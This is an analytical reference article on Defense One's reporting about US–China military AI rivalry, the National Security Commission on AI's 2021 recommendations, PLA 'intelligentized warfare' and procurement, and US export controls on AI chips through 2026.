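# Defense One's reporting on US–China military AI competition and the National Security Commission on AI

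## From Schmidt's 2017 warning to the commission's 2021 report

Defense One is an American trade publication on defence policy and military technology. Since 2017 its reporters and outside contributors have often treated military artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China. They also closely followed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In March 2021 the commissioners told the government that the United States was unprepared for the age of AI and that China could take the lead within a decade. Describing AI development this way, as a contest that one country wins and the other loses, is known as the race framing.

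Atlantic Media launched Defense One in 2013 and sold it, with the rest of its Government Executive group, to the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners in 2020. Its readers are mostly American defence officials, military officers, congressional staff and contractors. Staff reporters write the news. The site also publishes commentary, labelled "Ideas", in which outside authors, many of them from think tanks, argue for policies under their own names. The two look much alike on the page, so readers need to check whether a claim about China comes from a news story or a commentary.

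The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 created the commission. NSCAI's *Preface* describes its task as advising the President and Congress on how to advance AI and related technologies for national security. The commission had 15 members. According to NSCAI's list, six congressional committees, three in each chamber, nominated two members each, Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated two and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated one. Mac Thornberry, a Republican, nominated Schmidt, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, nominated Work. Some members came from universities, a NASA laboratory and venture capital. Four held senior posts at companies that sell computing services to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services.

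### Two early stories

Schmidt was warning about China's progress in AI before the commission existed. In November 2017, he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interviewed him that month at a summit on AI and global security. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* reported his forecast that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries" by 2030.

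Schmidt was less committed to these dates than the headline suggests. In the same conversation he assumed that the American lead "will continue over the next five years", which takes it to 2022, two years after China had supposedly drawn level. Defense One introduced the quotation by explaining that China had published a national AI plan that July and that its timeline had caught Schmidt's attention. He may well have been reading out Beijing's targets, which are a poor substitute for a forecast. His other evidence was an anecdote about a match in Wuzhen, where a computer program beat China's best player of the board game go. He had noticed that the country's top computer scientists were all in the audience, which suggests interest in AI but is weak evidence of capability.

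Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", though he still spoke of "fighting this conflict with one hand behind our back". He thought defining AI as a weapon was limiting at best and wrong at worst, because the same tool could also make a company or a whole economy more effective. He mostly criticized Washington. The Trump administration's 2018 budget request proposed cutting basic science and research by $4.3 billion, roughly 13 percent from 2016, while adding only $117 million for such work at the Pentagon. Its travel ban and other immigration limits kept out talented researchers, including Iranians whom Schmidt said he wanted "working for Alphabet and Google". On immigration, the national interest coincided with his company's hiring needs, and this kind of overlap continued when he joined the commission.

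Two years later, Defense One published a more alarming headline, "China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast". The article, *SecDef*, covered Defense Secretary Mark Esper's speech at the commission's own conference on 5 November 2019. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Esper said the Chinese government was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. He said separately that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes, but he named no buyer or region for these. Defense One's opening line combined the two statements, saying that the drones advertised as capable of lethal autonomy were going to the Middle East. Its next sentence omitted the qualifier "advertised" and said China was selling drones "capable of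 taking life with little or no human oversight".

An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Neither the speech nor the story establishes that a Chinese firm had sold one. Defense One's example was the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone with a machine gun, made by the company Ziyan. Ziyan advertised that it "autonomously performs" missions including reconnaissance and "targeted precision strikes", but that could describe a drone that flies itself to a point and fires at a target its operator chose beforehand. The story also cited a CNAS paper by Greg Allen, who by then worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Allen had written that Ziyan was negotiating sales of an earlier model, the A2, with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Neither Esper nor the reporter pointed to a test, a delivery or a use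 in combat.

The claim then returned to the commission. Its 2021 report listed the Blowfish A3 among the armed drones that China "is also currently exporting", citing the Defense One story in an endnote. Although the report kept the word "advertises", a manufacturer's brochure, mentioned at the commission's conference and reported in the trade press, had become a footnoted finding about Chinese exports without anyone adding evidence.

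### What the final report asked for

The commissioners voted to approve their final report on 1 March 2021. It ran to some 750 pages, with 16 chapters and detailed "blueprints for action" that included draft legislation. Schmidt and Work stated the main finding in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an AI "peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. NSCAI's *Final Report* describes a China with the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within the next decade if trends did not change. This moved the date from 2025, as given in the 2017 talk, to about 2031. The commissioners also wrote that the United States "remains" the world's AI leader. The case for alarm therefore rested on the trends and on how fast the government was adopting AI.

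The commission recommended an "AI-ready" Department of Defense by 2025 and set the same date for the intelligence agencies. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* explains that data about a target currently passes in sequence from a sensor through several people to a weapon. Software could take over some of these steps and eventually link many sensors and weapons in a web, which would shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. To be AI-ready, troops would need basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software for using AI throughout training, exercises and operations. By the end of 2021, the department was to set performance goals for AI readiness and settle the design of a joint warfighting network. It was also to give up older systems ill-suited to this kind of war. The definition of "AI-ready" contains no numbers, and the commissioners left it to the Pentagon to devise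 measures of success.

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) recommends that Congress double non-defence spending on AI research and development every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That takes five doublings, so the first would have to fall in fiscal 2022, not 2021. Part of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation, a sister to the National Science Foundation that would help turn research into usable products. Its budget would eventually reach about $20 billion a year for AI and other technologies. Total federal research spending would rise to at least 1 percent of GDP.

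The target for defence research on AI was $8 billion a year by 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) put the existing level at about $1.5 billion. Federal Budget IQ (2021), a newsletter that sorted the report's funding appendix by agency, also listed $8 billion for Defense Department research and development. In the chairmen's letter, Schmidt and Work call $40 billion for federal AI research a "modest down payment". This equals the sum of the $32 billion and the $8 billion, although they gave no breakdown. They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, including perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories.

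To coordinate all this, the commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the Vice President. They modeled it on the National Security Council, which an earlier generation had created to deal with post-war problems. The new council would write a national technology strategy and weigh security, economic and scientific interests against one another.

Defense One ran two pieces on the report, and neither reproduced these proposals quite accurately. *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* was the news story, and *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* was commentary by Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of CNAS.

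| Proposal | The commission's terms | Defense One, news | Defense One, commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026, non-defence AI only | $32 billion for non-defence research; "AI" missing | $32 billion for federal AI research; "non-defence" missing |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025, as Marine Corps Times reported it | No figure | "At least" $8 billion a year; no date |
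| All federal research | At least 1 percent of GDP | No figure | 1 percent of GDP |
| White House council | Led by the Vice President | Chaired by the Vice President | Led by "a new principal" |

These small slips change the meaning. Without "AI", the $32 billion describes the government's entire civilian research budget, of which AI was a small fraction. Leaving out "non-defence" makes the figure seem to include the Pentagon's $8 billion, so the total request looks a fifth smaller than it was.

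### The case against banning autonomous weapons

Lamberth and Rasser expected the commission's position on autonomous weapons to be the most controversial part of the report. The news story left it out, which is odd for a defence publication.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The commissioners judged that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could meet those rules, and already had, provided a human commander or operator authorised their use. Their best evidence was a study that attributed about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by American forces in Afghanistan to mistaken identification. Better recognition software might prevent some of those deaths, whether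 it controlled an autonomous weapon or advised a human gunner.

In the commission's account, an engagement is authorised if a person approves it against a target or group of targets. The machine can then complete the remaining steps alone, and the person remains accountable. A weapon that loiters for a long time in a changing city would need more frequent approval than one operating underwater, where surroundings are predictable and there are few civilians. The commissioners rejected requiring human approval at every step because they thought it might lead commanders to return to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

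The commissioners also judged existing Pentagon procedures sufficient. A 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before fielding. The commissioners found "little evidence" of similar care in Russia and China, largely because neither government had published an equivalent directive and their procedures were "secret, if they exist at all". Secrecy is a fair reason for distrust, but it is not evidence of how China reviews its weapons.

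The commissioners gave several arguments against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. States had discussed the matter at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Compliance would be impossible to verify, because a weapon's autonomy depends on its code, and no military would let foreign inspectors read that at short notice. Russia and China would probably sign the treaty and ignore it, while the United States and its allies complied. If some allies joined a ban without the United States, allied and American forces would find it harder to fight together. The commissioners could still accept limits on particular types of weapon once someone found a way to verify them.

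In place of a ban they proposed five safeguards:

- The United States should state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, write this into its next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to say the same.
- It should discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries. One possible result was an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement; another was a set of "tripwires" in the software to stop a clash from escalating automatically.
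- With allies, it should develop standards for designing, testing and using such weapons.
- It should fund ways to verify future agreements, for example tamper-evident records of what a weapon did, open to spot checks.
- It should pay for research into features that keep unauthorised users from operating or reprogramming a weapon, and share them with rivals where appropriate.

The nuclear pledge is in tension with the argument against a treaty. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify the pledge either, but recommended it anyway, reasoning that each side has less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it believes the other has none. Supporters of a ban could say the same about autonomous weapons generally. The difference seems to be that the pledge restated existing American policy, whereas a ban would have meant giving up weapons the commissioners expected to be useful.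 The argument against a treaty therefore depends less on verification and more on military advantage than the chapter suggests.

The arms control community was unpersuaded. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control advocates that no one can trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* saw a weakness in the idea of authorisation, because the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. The commissioners had worried that unpredictable systems could set off a war between states, but they gave much less space to how that unpredictability would affect nearby civilians.

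### Whose advice was it?

The news story was the more sceptical of the two Defense One pieces. It noted that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services all had people on a commission of only 15, and asked whose values the report represented. Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory said that the country needed universities, defence contractors, technology companies and small businesses. Horvitz's abstention covered only one member and one subject, and the report also recommended a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, which all four companies sell. In the commission's defence, members of Congress had nominated three of the four executives and Mattis had nominated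 the fourth, Moore. A panel without such people would also have known less about how the technology works.

The story also covered a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, to make the commission follow transparency law. A judge had ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release records. Defense One noted that this was awkward for a body urging more openness about the government's own use of AI. Eleven days after the vote, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that they had "operated in a transparent manner" for two years, but did not mention that a court had ordered part of that transparency.

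Lamberth and Rasser raised neither matter. They called the report "a concrete and comprehensive plan" and urged policymakers to act on it. Their author note discloses that they had written a CNAS report proposing a national technology strategy, and they praised the commission for beginning one. The note does not disclose that Work had been chief executive of CNAS before he became deputy secretary of defence, and had returned afterwards as a senior fellow. CNAS had also supplied Schmidt's interviewer in 2017 and the paper behind the Blowfish story in 2019. These ties don't make the commentary wrong, but they do mean that its praise came from inside a small circle and was not an independent assessment of the report.

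### What the government carried out

The commission had been sending Congress recommendations since its early days, and Congress enacted several of them in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, before the final report appeared. The same act created a White House office to coordinate AI research and formalised a network of national AI research institutes.

The research budget is the easiest recommendation to check, and the government fell far short of it. According to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the doubling plan called for $16 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The government spent about $3.3 billion, a fifth of that. Spending grew roughly 27 percent a year from the $1 billion baseline, which is fast for a federal programme but far below the 100 percent the plan required. SCSP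 (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, had complained of the same gap a year earlier.

Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, but researchers outside the companies lacked public money. The commission's chairmen had worried in 2021 that only a few big firms and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, cites a Stanford finding that academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

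The Biden administration, which received the report in its second month, never set up the proposed council under the Vice President. Congress did not create an independent National Technology Foundation either. Instead, it added a technology directorate to the existing National Science Foundation in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, then appropriated less for the agency than the act allowed.

The nuclear safeguard was the most successful of the commission's proposed safeguards, perhaps because it required no concessions. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot verify compliance with either statement, a limit the commissioners had accepted when they proposed the safeguard.

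## China's "intelligentized warfare": what was reported and what the evidence shows, 2019 to 2026

The commissioners were alarmed largely by where China was heading. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects a form of war organised around AI and autonomous systems, which it calls "intelligentized warfare". Chinese strategists place it third, after mechanization, which means fielding modern tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization, which means connecting those weapons through digital networks and collecting their data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, explains that AI comes next because networked weapons produce vast amounts of data, which the PLA wants AI to manage. The PLA also wants AI to speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.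 The stages overlap, so units can work on all of them at once.

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) gives a rough measure of what Chinese writers expect from intelligentized warfare. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization. The most common use was decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), operations against an enemy's thinking (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

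In command, AI would sift sensor data, propose plans and predict their likely outcomes. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that PLA writers expect humans and machines to make decisions together, each making up for what the other lacks. Some PLA Daily articles go further and describe a progression in which officers first ask a language model about similar past wars, then have it draft reconnaissance and firing plans, and finally let AI dominate decisions during combat. Unmanned weapons would fight in swarms that organise themselves, with no single machine in charge. "Cognitive domain operations" would use deepfakes, tailored disinformation and analysis of online behaviour to change what enemy populations and commanders believe and decide.

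Only the broad outline of intelligentized warfare is official Chinese policy. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) traces it to Xi Jinping's speech at the 2017 party congress, which called for faster intelligentization. (Takagi writes that the idea was absent in 2017, apparently a slip.) The 2019 defence white paper took it up, and the 14th Five-Year Plan told the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy 2020* treats it as the dominant model of future conflict. In July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). But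 Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and kept its definitions purposely vague. More specific ideas, such as swarms that think like bees, come from individual officers and academics.

### Two articles in Defense One

At the start of their 2021 Defense One commentary, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Chris Bassler and Ben Noon wrote that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan", and that the theorists' writings were "not authoritative". Some of those writings were fanciful. One author expected Star Wars to "become a reality". Others imagined fighter pilots directing drones from "mothership" aircraft, or PLA leaders dominating opposing commanders psychologically by making better and faster decisions.

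The article becomes less cautious as it goes on. It starts to present the theorists' hopes as things "the PLA plans" to do, and its last paragraph opens with "China believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance." Bassler and Noon offered no official document to justify the change.

Their advice was more measured than that sentence. They thought both countries might invest heavily and end up evenly matched, with the United States perhaps gaining an advantage by delegating decisions to lower commanders. They thought China's highly centralised decision-making system would give an enemy an obvious target. They wanted the American military to study how to attack such systems, tell the public more about the PLA's progress and prepare its own troops for confusion and deception. They also admitted that China might be "merely stumbling along" a path close to the American one.

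In March 2025, Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, described the Intelligent Precision Strike System, a product of the state-owned arms maker Norinco. In their account, the system sends out drones and builds a model of the battlefield from their live data. It tracks targets, plans strikes and distributes firing information, and can then carry out follow-up strikes. People give the commands to fire, but almost everything else is autonomous.

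That leaves people with less control than it might seem, since the officer giving the order would be approving a plan that software had produced from its own assessment of the battlefield. Singer and Graham do not say whether each follow-up strike needs a new order. This matters because, under the commission's idea of authorisation, one human approval could cover a whole group of targets.

The claim of autonomy comes from a video Norinco played at its booth at the November 2024 Zhuhai air show. Chinese commentators also praised how the system combined intelligence from several sources. Singer and Graham report that the PLA had used it in a recent exercise, but they don't give the date, place, unit, number of drones or success rate. The line under the headline nevertheless presents the system's abilities as fact. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, had already cautioned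 that the sophistication of such weapons was hard to evaluate, and that those advertised as autonomous built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles. Near the end of their article, Singer and Graham acknowledge that the PLA still has to prove its AI tools under real-world conditions.

### A forecast that has come due

In its 2019 story on Esper's speech, Defense One quoted Zeng Yi, a Norinco executive, as saying that there would be "no people fighting" on future battlefields, and gave 2025 as the earliest date for this. As Defense One printed it, the forecast was wrong, since that year has passed and people are still fighting. Even in Ukraine, where drones are used heavily, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that people flew most of them manually and that the drones did not coordinate with one another.

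However, Zeng seems not to have made the prediction in that form. The likely source is Greg Allen's CNAS paper *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which the same story cited for its Blowfish example. Allen quotes Zeng's sentence from a speech at a Beijing defence forum in October 2018, with no date for the prediction. Defense One combined it with another of Zeng's predictions, that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

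The prediction Zeng did make is harder to judge, because "commonplace" has no clear threshold and governments still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. If he meant that such weapons would do much of the ordinary fighting, the manually flown drones in Ukraine are strong evidence against him. He might be right if he meant only that many armies would own a few. His own company's showpiece, displayed weeks before 2025 began, still relied on people to give the order to fire. Zeng was also selling weapons, and he told his audience that growing military use of AI was "inevitable".

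### What the PLA has been buying

Purchasing records are better evidence than a sales video because a buyer has to commit money. They also give some idea of how military-civil fusion works in practice. Under this policy, the Chinese government makes civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and vice versa. Singer and Graham cited U-Tenet, a small firm whose products include a "decision-making brain" for planning operations. A Chinese consultancy said the firm had a database of more than a million documents and 300 terabytes of military imagery.

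In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector, and Norinco was among the three state firms with the most contracts. But firms reporting no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010.

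The PLA does buy from a wide range of companies, as Defense One had suggested, but the CSET researchers could not tell whether military-civil fusion was the reason. Their category also depends on what firms disclose about their owners, and 764 small contracts may be worth less than a handful of large ones. Some evidence suggests that commercial language models are also reaching the military through procurement. In an investigation that Taipei Times (2025) reprinted, Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

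A later CSET paper, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined what the PLA wanted to buy. It drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or public invitations to bid, from the same two years. The researchers found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking against the original Chinese. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from news and social media, ways to detect American ships and submarines, and tools for making and spotting deepfakes.

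Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, building prototypes and revising them quickly, and they want the Pentagon to speed up its own purchasing in response. Their interpretation is plausible, but small, hurried orders could also come from a bureaucracy making unrelated small purchases. Telling the two apart would require knowing which products units kept using, and that information isn't in requests for bids.

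The figure of 9,000 also needs care because it covers anything that supports AI or autonomy, including virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing, and excludes classified projects. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. They did not count requests by purpose because many were too vague or fitted several categories. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations because the documents have disappeared from the internet and the researchers chose not to cite individual ones.

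### Doubts about data and command

Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI than the trade-show commentators. For his 2024 study, Bresnick found 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates had written 20 of these and researchers in the defence industry another 16. The specialists worried about how the PLA collected and managed data, the quality of its sensors, and its weak standards and testing. Some doubted that communications would survive an intense war. Others feared that untrustworthy systems might kill civilians, fire on their own side or escalate a conflict. Many thought China was still behind the United States.

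These authors were writing for Chinese colleagues, in a system where criticising the armed forces can harm a career, so their complaints deserve some weight. Bresnick allowed for their reluctance to criticise by treating a recommendation to develop something as evidence that China lacked it. That rule is understandable, but it can overstate what China lacked, since engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work. Many of the authors also had no access to secret programmes and may not have known how far the PLA had got.

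For the RAND study, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with news coverage and officers' statements. Much of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Researchers were working on ways to recognise objects underwater, infer an approaching drone's purpose and divide targets among a swarm. Data was still a problem, especially for undersea operations and air combat. The proposed remedies were to collect more of it, supplement it with simulations and design algorithms that learn from small samples.

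Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that units were using any of this. The evidence of actual use is strongest for logistics, with reports from several regions of AI managing warehouses and supplies. They also found many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. The PLA publications contained only concepts for faster combat decisions and teams of cooperating machines.

The gap may be closing. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed researchers at the National University of Defense Technology testing a swarm of more than 200 drones with one operator. According to the broadcast, the drones could fly in formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Defense News, 2026) cites an analyst in Taiwan who said that China may have overtaken the United States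 in AI for drone swarms. The test is better evidence than a journal article, but a televised demonstration gives little indication of how a swarm would cope with jamming or enemy fire.

Wang and colleagues also doubted that AI could yet take over the whole kill chain. They thought existing systems were well suited to spotting and classifying targets but too brittle for many tactical decisions. This assessment was of the models of late 2025 and is the part of their study most likely to become outdated quickly.

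The PLA's command problems may last longer. Its own writers complain of "five incapables", officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report published in November, describes further weaknesses. For the report, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. Chinese units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which could cause confusion or delay in combat. Corruption has led to falsified training certificates and proficiency reports. The report also predicts that the PLA will have trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and hitting unplanned targets. Norinco advertises its strike system for much the same job.

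Jones and colleagues focused on the PLA's weaknesses because most studies dwell on its strengths, so their report is not a balanced audit. Its findings are consistent with the evidence of rapid, cheap experimentation, since an army can buy hundreds of promising prototypes and still be unable to combine them in a war. The PLA's weaknesses also help to explain the buying. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for shortcomings in its officer corps, and Bresnick told Defense News that leaders value them because most of their people lack battlefield experience. But an inexperienced officer is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. Falsified reports would add to this problem if they ended up in the data the software relies on.

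### Can AI replace a commander?

This question became more pressing on 24 January 2026, when China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, and that Xi hopes machines will make up for the loss of those commanders. Lim sees this as contradicting PLA Daily's repeated insistence that only a human commander can make the final decision and bear responsibility for it.

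To measure that insistence, Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number asserting a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim concludes that the more the newspaper covers intelligent warfare, the more often it repeats the assurance. This is true of the totals, but articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the assurances only went from roughly five per hundred AI articles to six. Articles linking AI to command about tripled, nearly as fast as the assurances grew. The newspaper's editors have mostly kept repeating an established line as coverage of the subject grew. A keyword search also can't separate a considered argument from a stock phrase, and Lim does not claim to know what officers privately think.

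The link between the purges and AI is therefore an interpretation of Xi's motives. Xi had wanted military AI since at least 2017, and he could have removed the generals for a separate reason, either loyalty or corruption.

Some senior officers want to hand more decisions to machines. In an article in the journal *China Military Science*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed using algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Sizov, 2026). In another article in the journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology preferred joint decision-making, with AI helping commanders process information and develop their plans. The two proposals could coexist if people set the plan and machines made the split-second choices within it,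 but a commander who can't follow those choices would have trouble taking responsibility for them. In remarks to the Politburo that July, as Xinhua reported them, Xi called for more unmanned and intelligent technology but left open who would make the decisions.

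## Export controls on AI chips, from the commission's advice to the 2026 distillation dispute

Chinese military AI depends partly on American hardware. Training and running AI models takes a lot of computing power, and American companies design most of the chips best suited to this work. In 2021 the commissioners wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. They intended export controls, government rules that ban sales abroad or require a license for them, to help keep that lead.

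In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commissioners expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because the algorithms were already widely available. They thought chip-making machines were a better target because none of the leading companies that made them were Chinese. They focused on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and especially on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and argon fluoride immersion machines that can make chips at the 16-nanometre generation and below. They wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for licences to sell these machines to China. That would make it hard for China to build cutting-edge factories and would complicate repairs at its existing ones.

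The commissioners proposed much lighter controls on the AI chips themselves. A company selling high-end chips to China would have to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report its sales every quarter. The commissioners admitted that such rules would not stop a determined adversary, but warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage American industry. Nineteen months later, the government restricted AI chips directly, going further than the commissioners had asked.

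### How a chip control works, and how it fails

Officials set a limit on performance and require a licence to sell any chip above it. One measure, total processing performance, is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Controls on manufacturing equipment keep Chinese factories from making equally good substitutes. With fewer or slower chips, Chinese developers have to train smaller models, train them for less time or serve fewer users. If the PLA gets its models from those developers, they will be weaker too.

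Export controls can fail at several points. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first limits by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips, according to a CSIS paper (Allen, 2025). The Commerce Department judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Customers can also stockpile chips before a limit takes effect and use them for years. Smugglers can route chips through third countries. A Chinese company can also rent time in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without any chip entering China.

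Equipment controls have a different weakness, because American officials do not control all the suppliers. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The commissioners were therefore right to insist on cooperation from allies, who have since followed only part of their advice. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that the Netherlands had denied China EUV machines, but that toolmakers still sold it "vast quantities" of other capable equipment. This included deep ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, a category that includes argon fluoride immersion tools. CNAS (2026) complained in April that ASML was still selling and servicing equipment in China.

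### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chip-making tools, which Allen says reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy. A year later it widened them to cover the slower chips. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

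Policy on Nvidia's sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. David Feith, who favours strict controls, told Congress that the chip's memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI on a large scale. The administration reversed the ban after months of lobbying by Nvidia. The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the ban a "failure" that only strengthened Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Officials also hoped that relaxing it would revive talks with Beijing. The government would take a share of the proceeds under the new arrangement, according to The Washington Times (2025).

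On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a former White House adviser on Asia, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. By late April no H200s had reached China because Beijing had not allowed its companies to buy them, which favoured domestic chipmakers. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes Chinese policy as a hedge, in which the government supports domestic chipmakers while companies keep their access to foreign technology.

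When officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, they also made it easier for exporters to supply Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS closed this gap with guidance on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the licence requirement for such sales dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the intervening year, and that data centres could keep using them.

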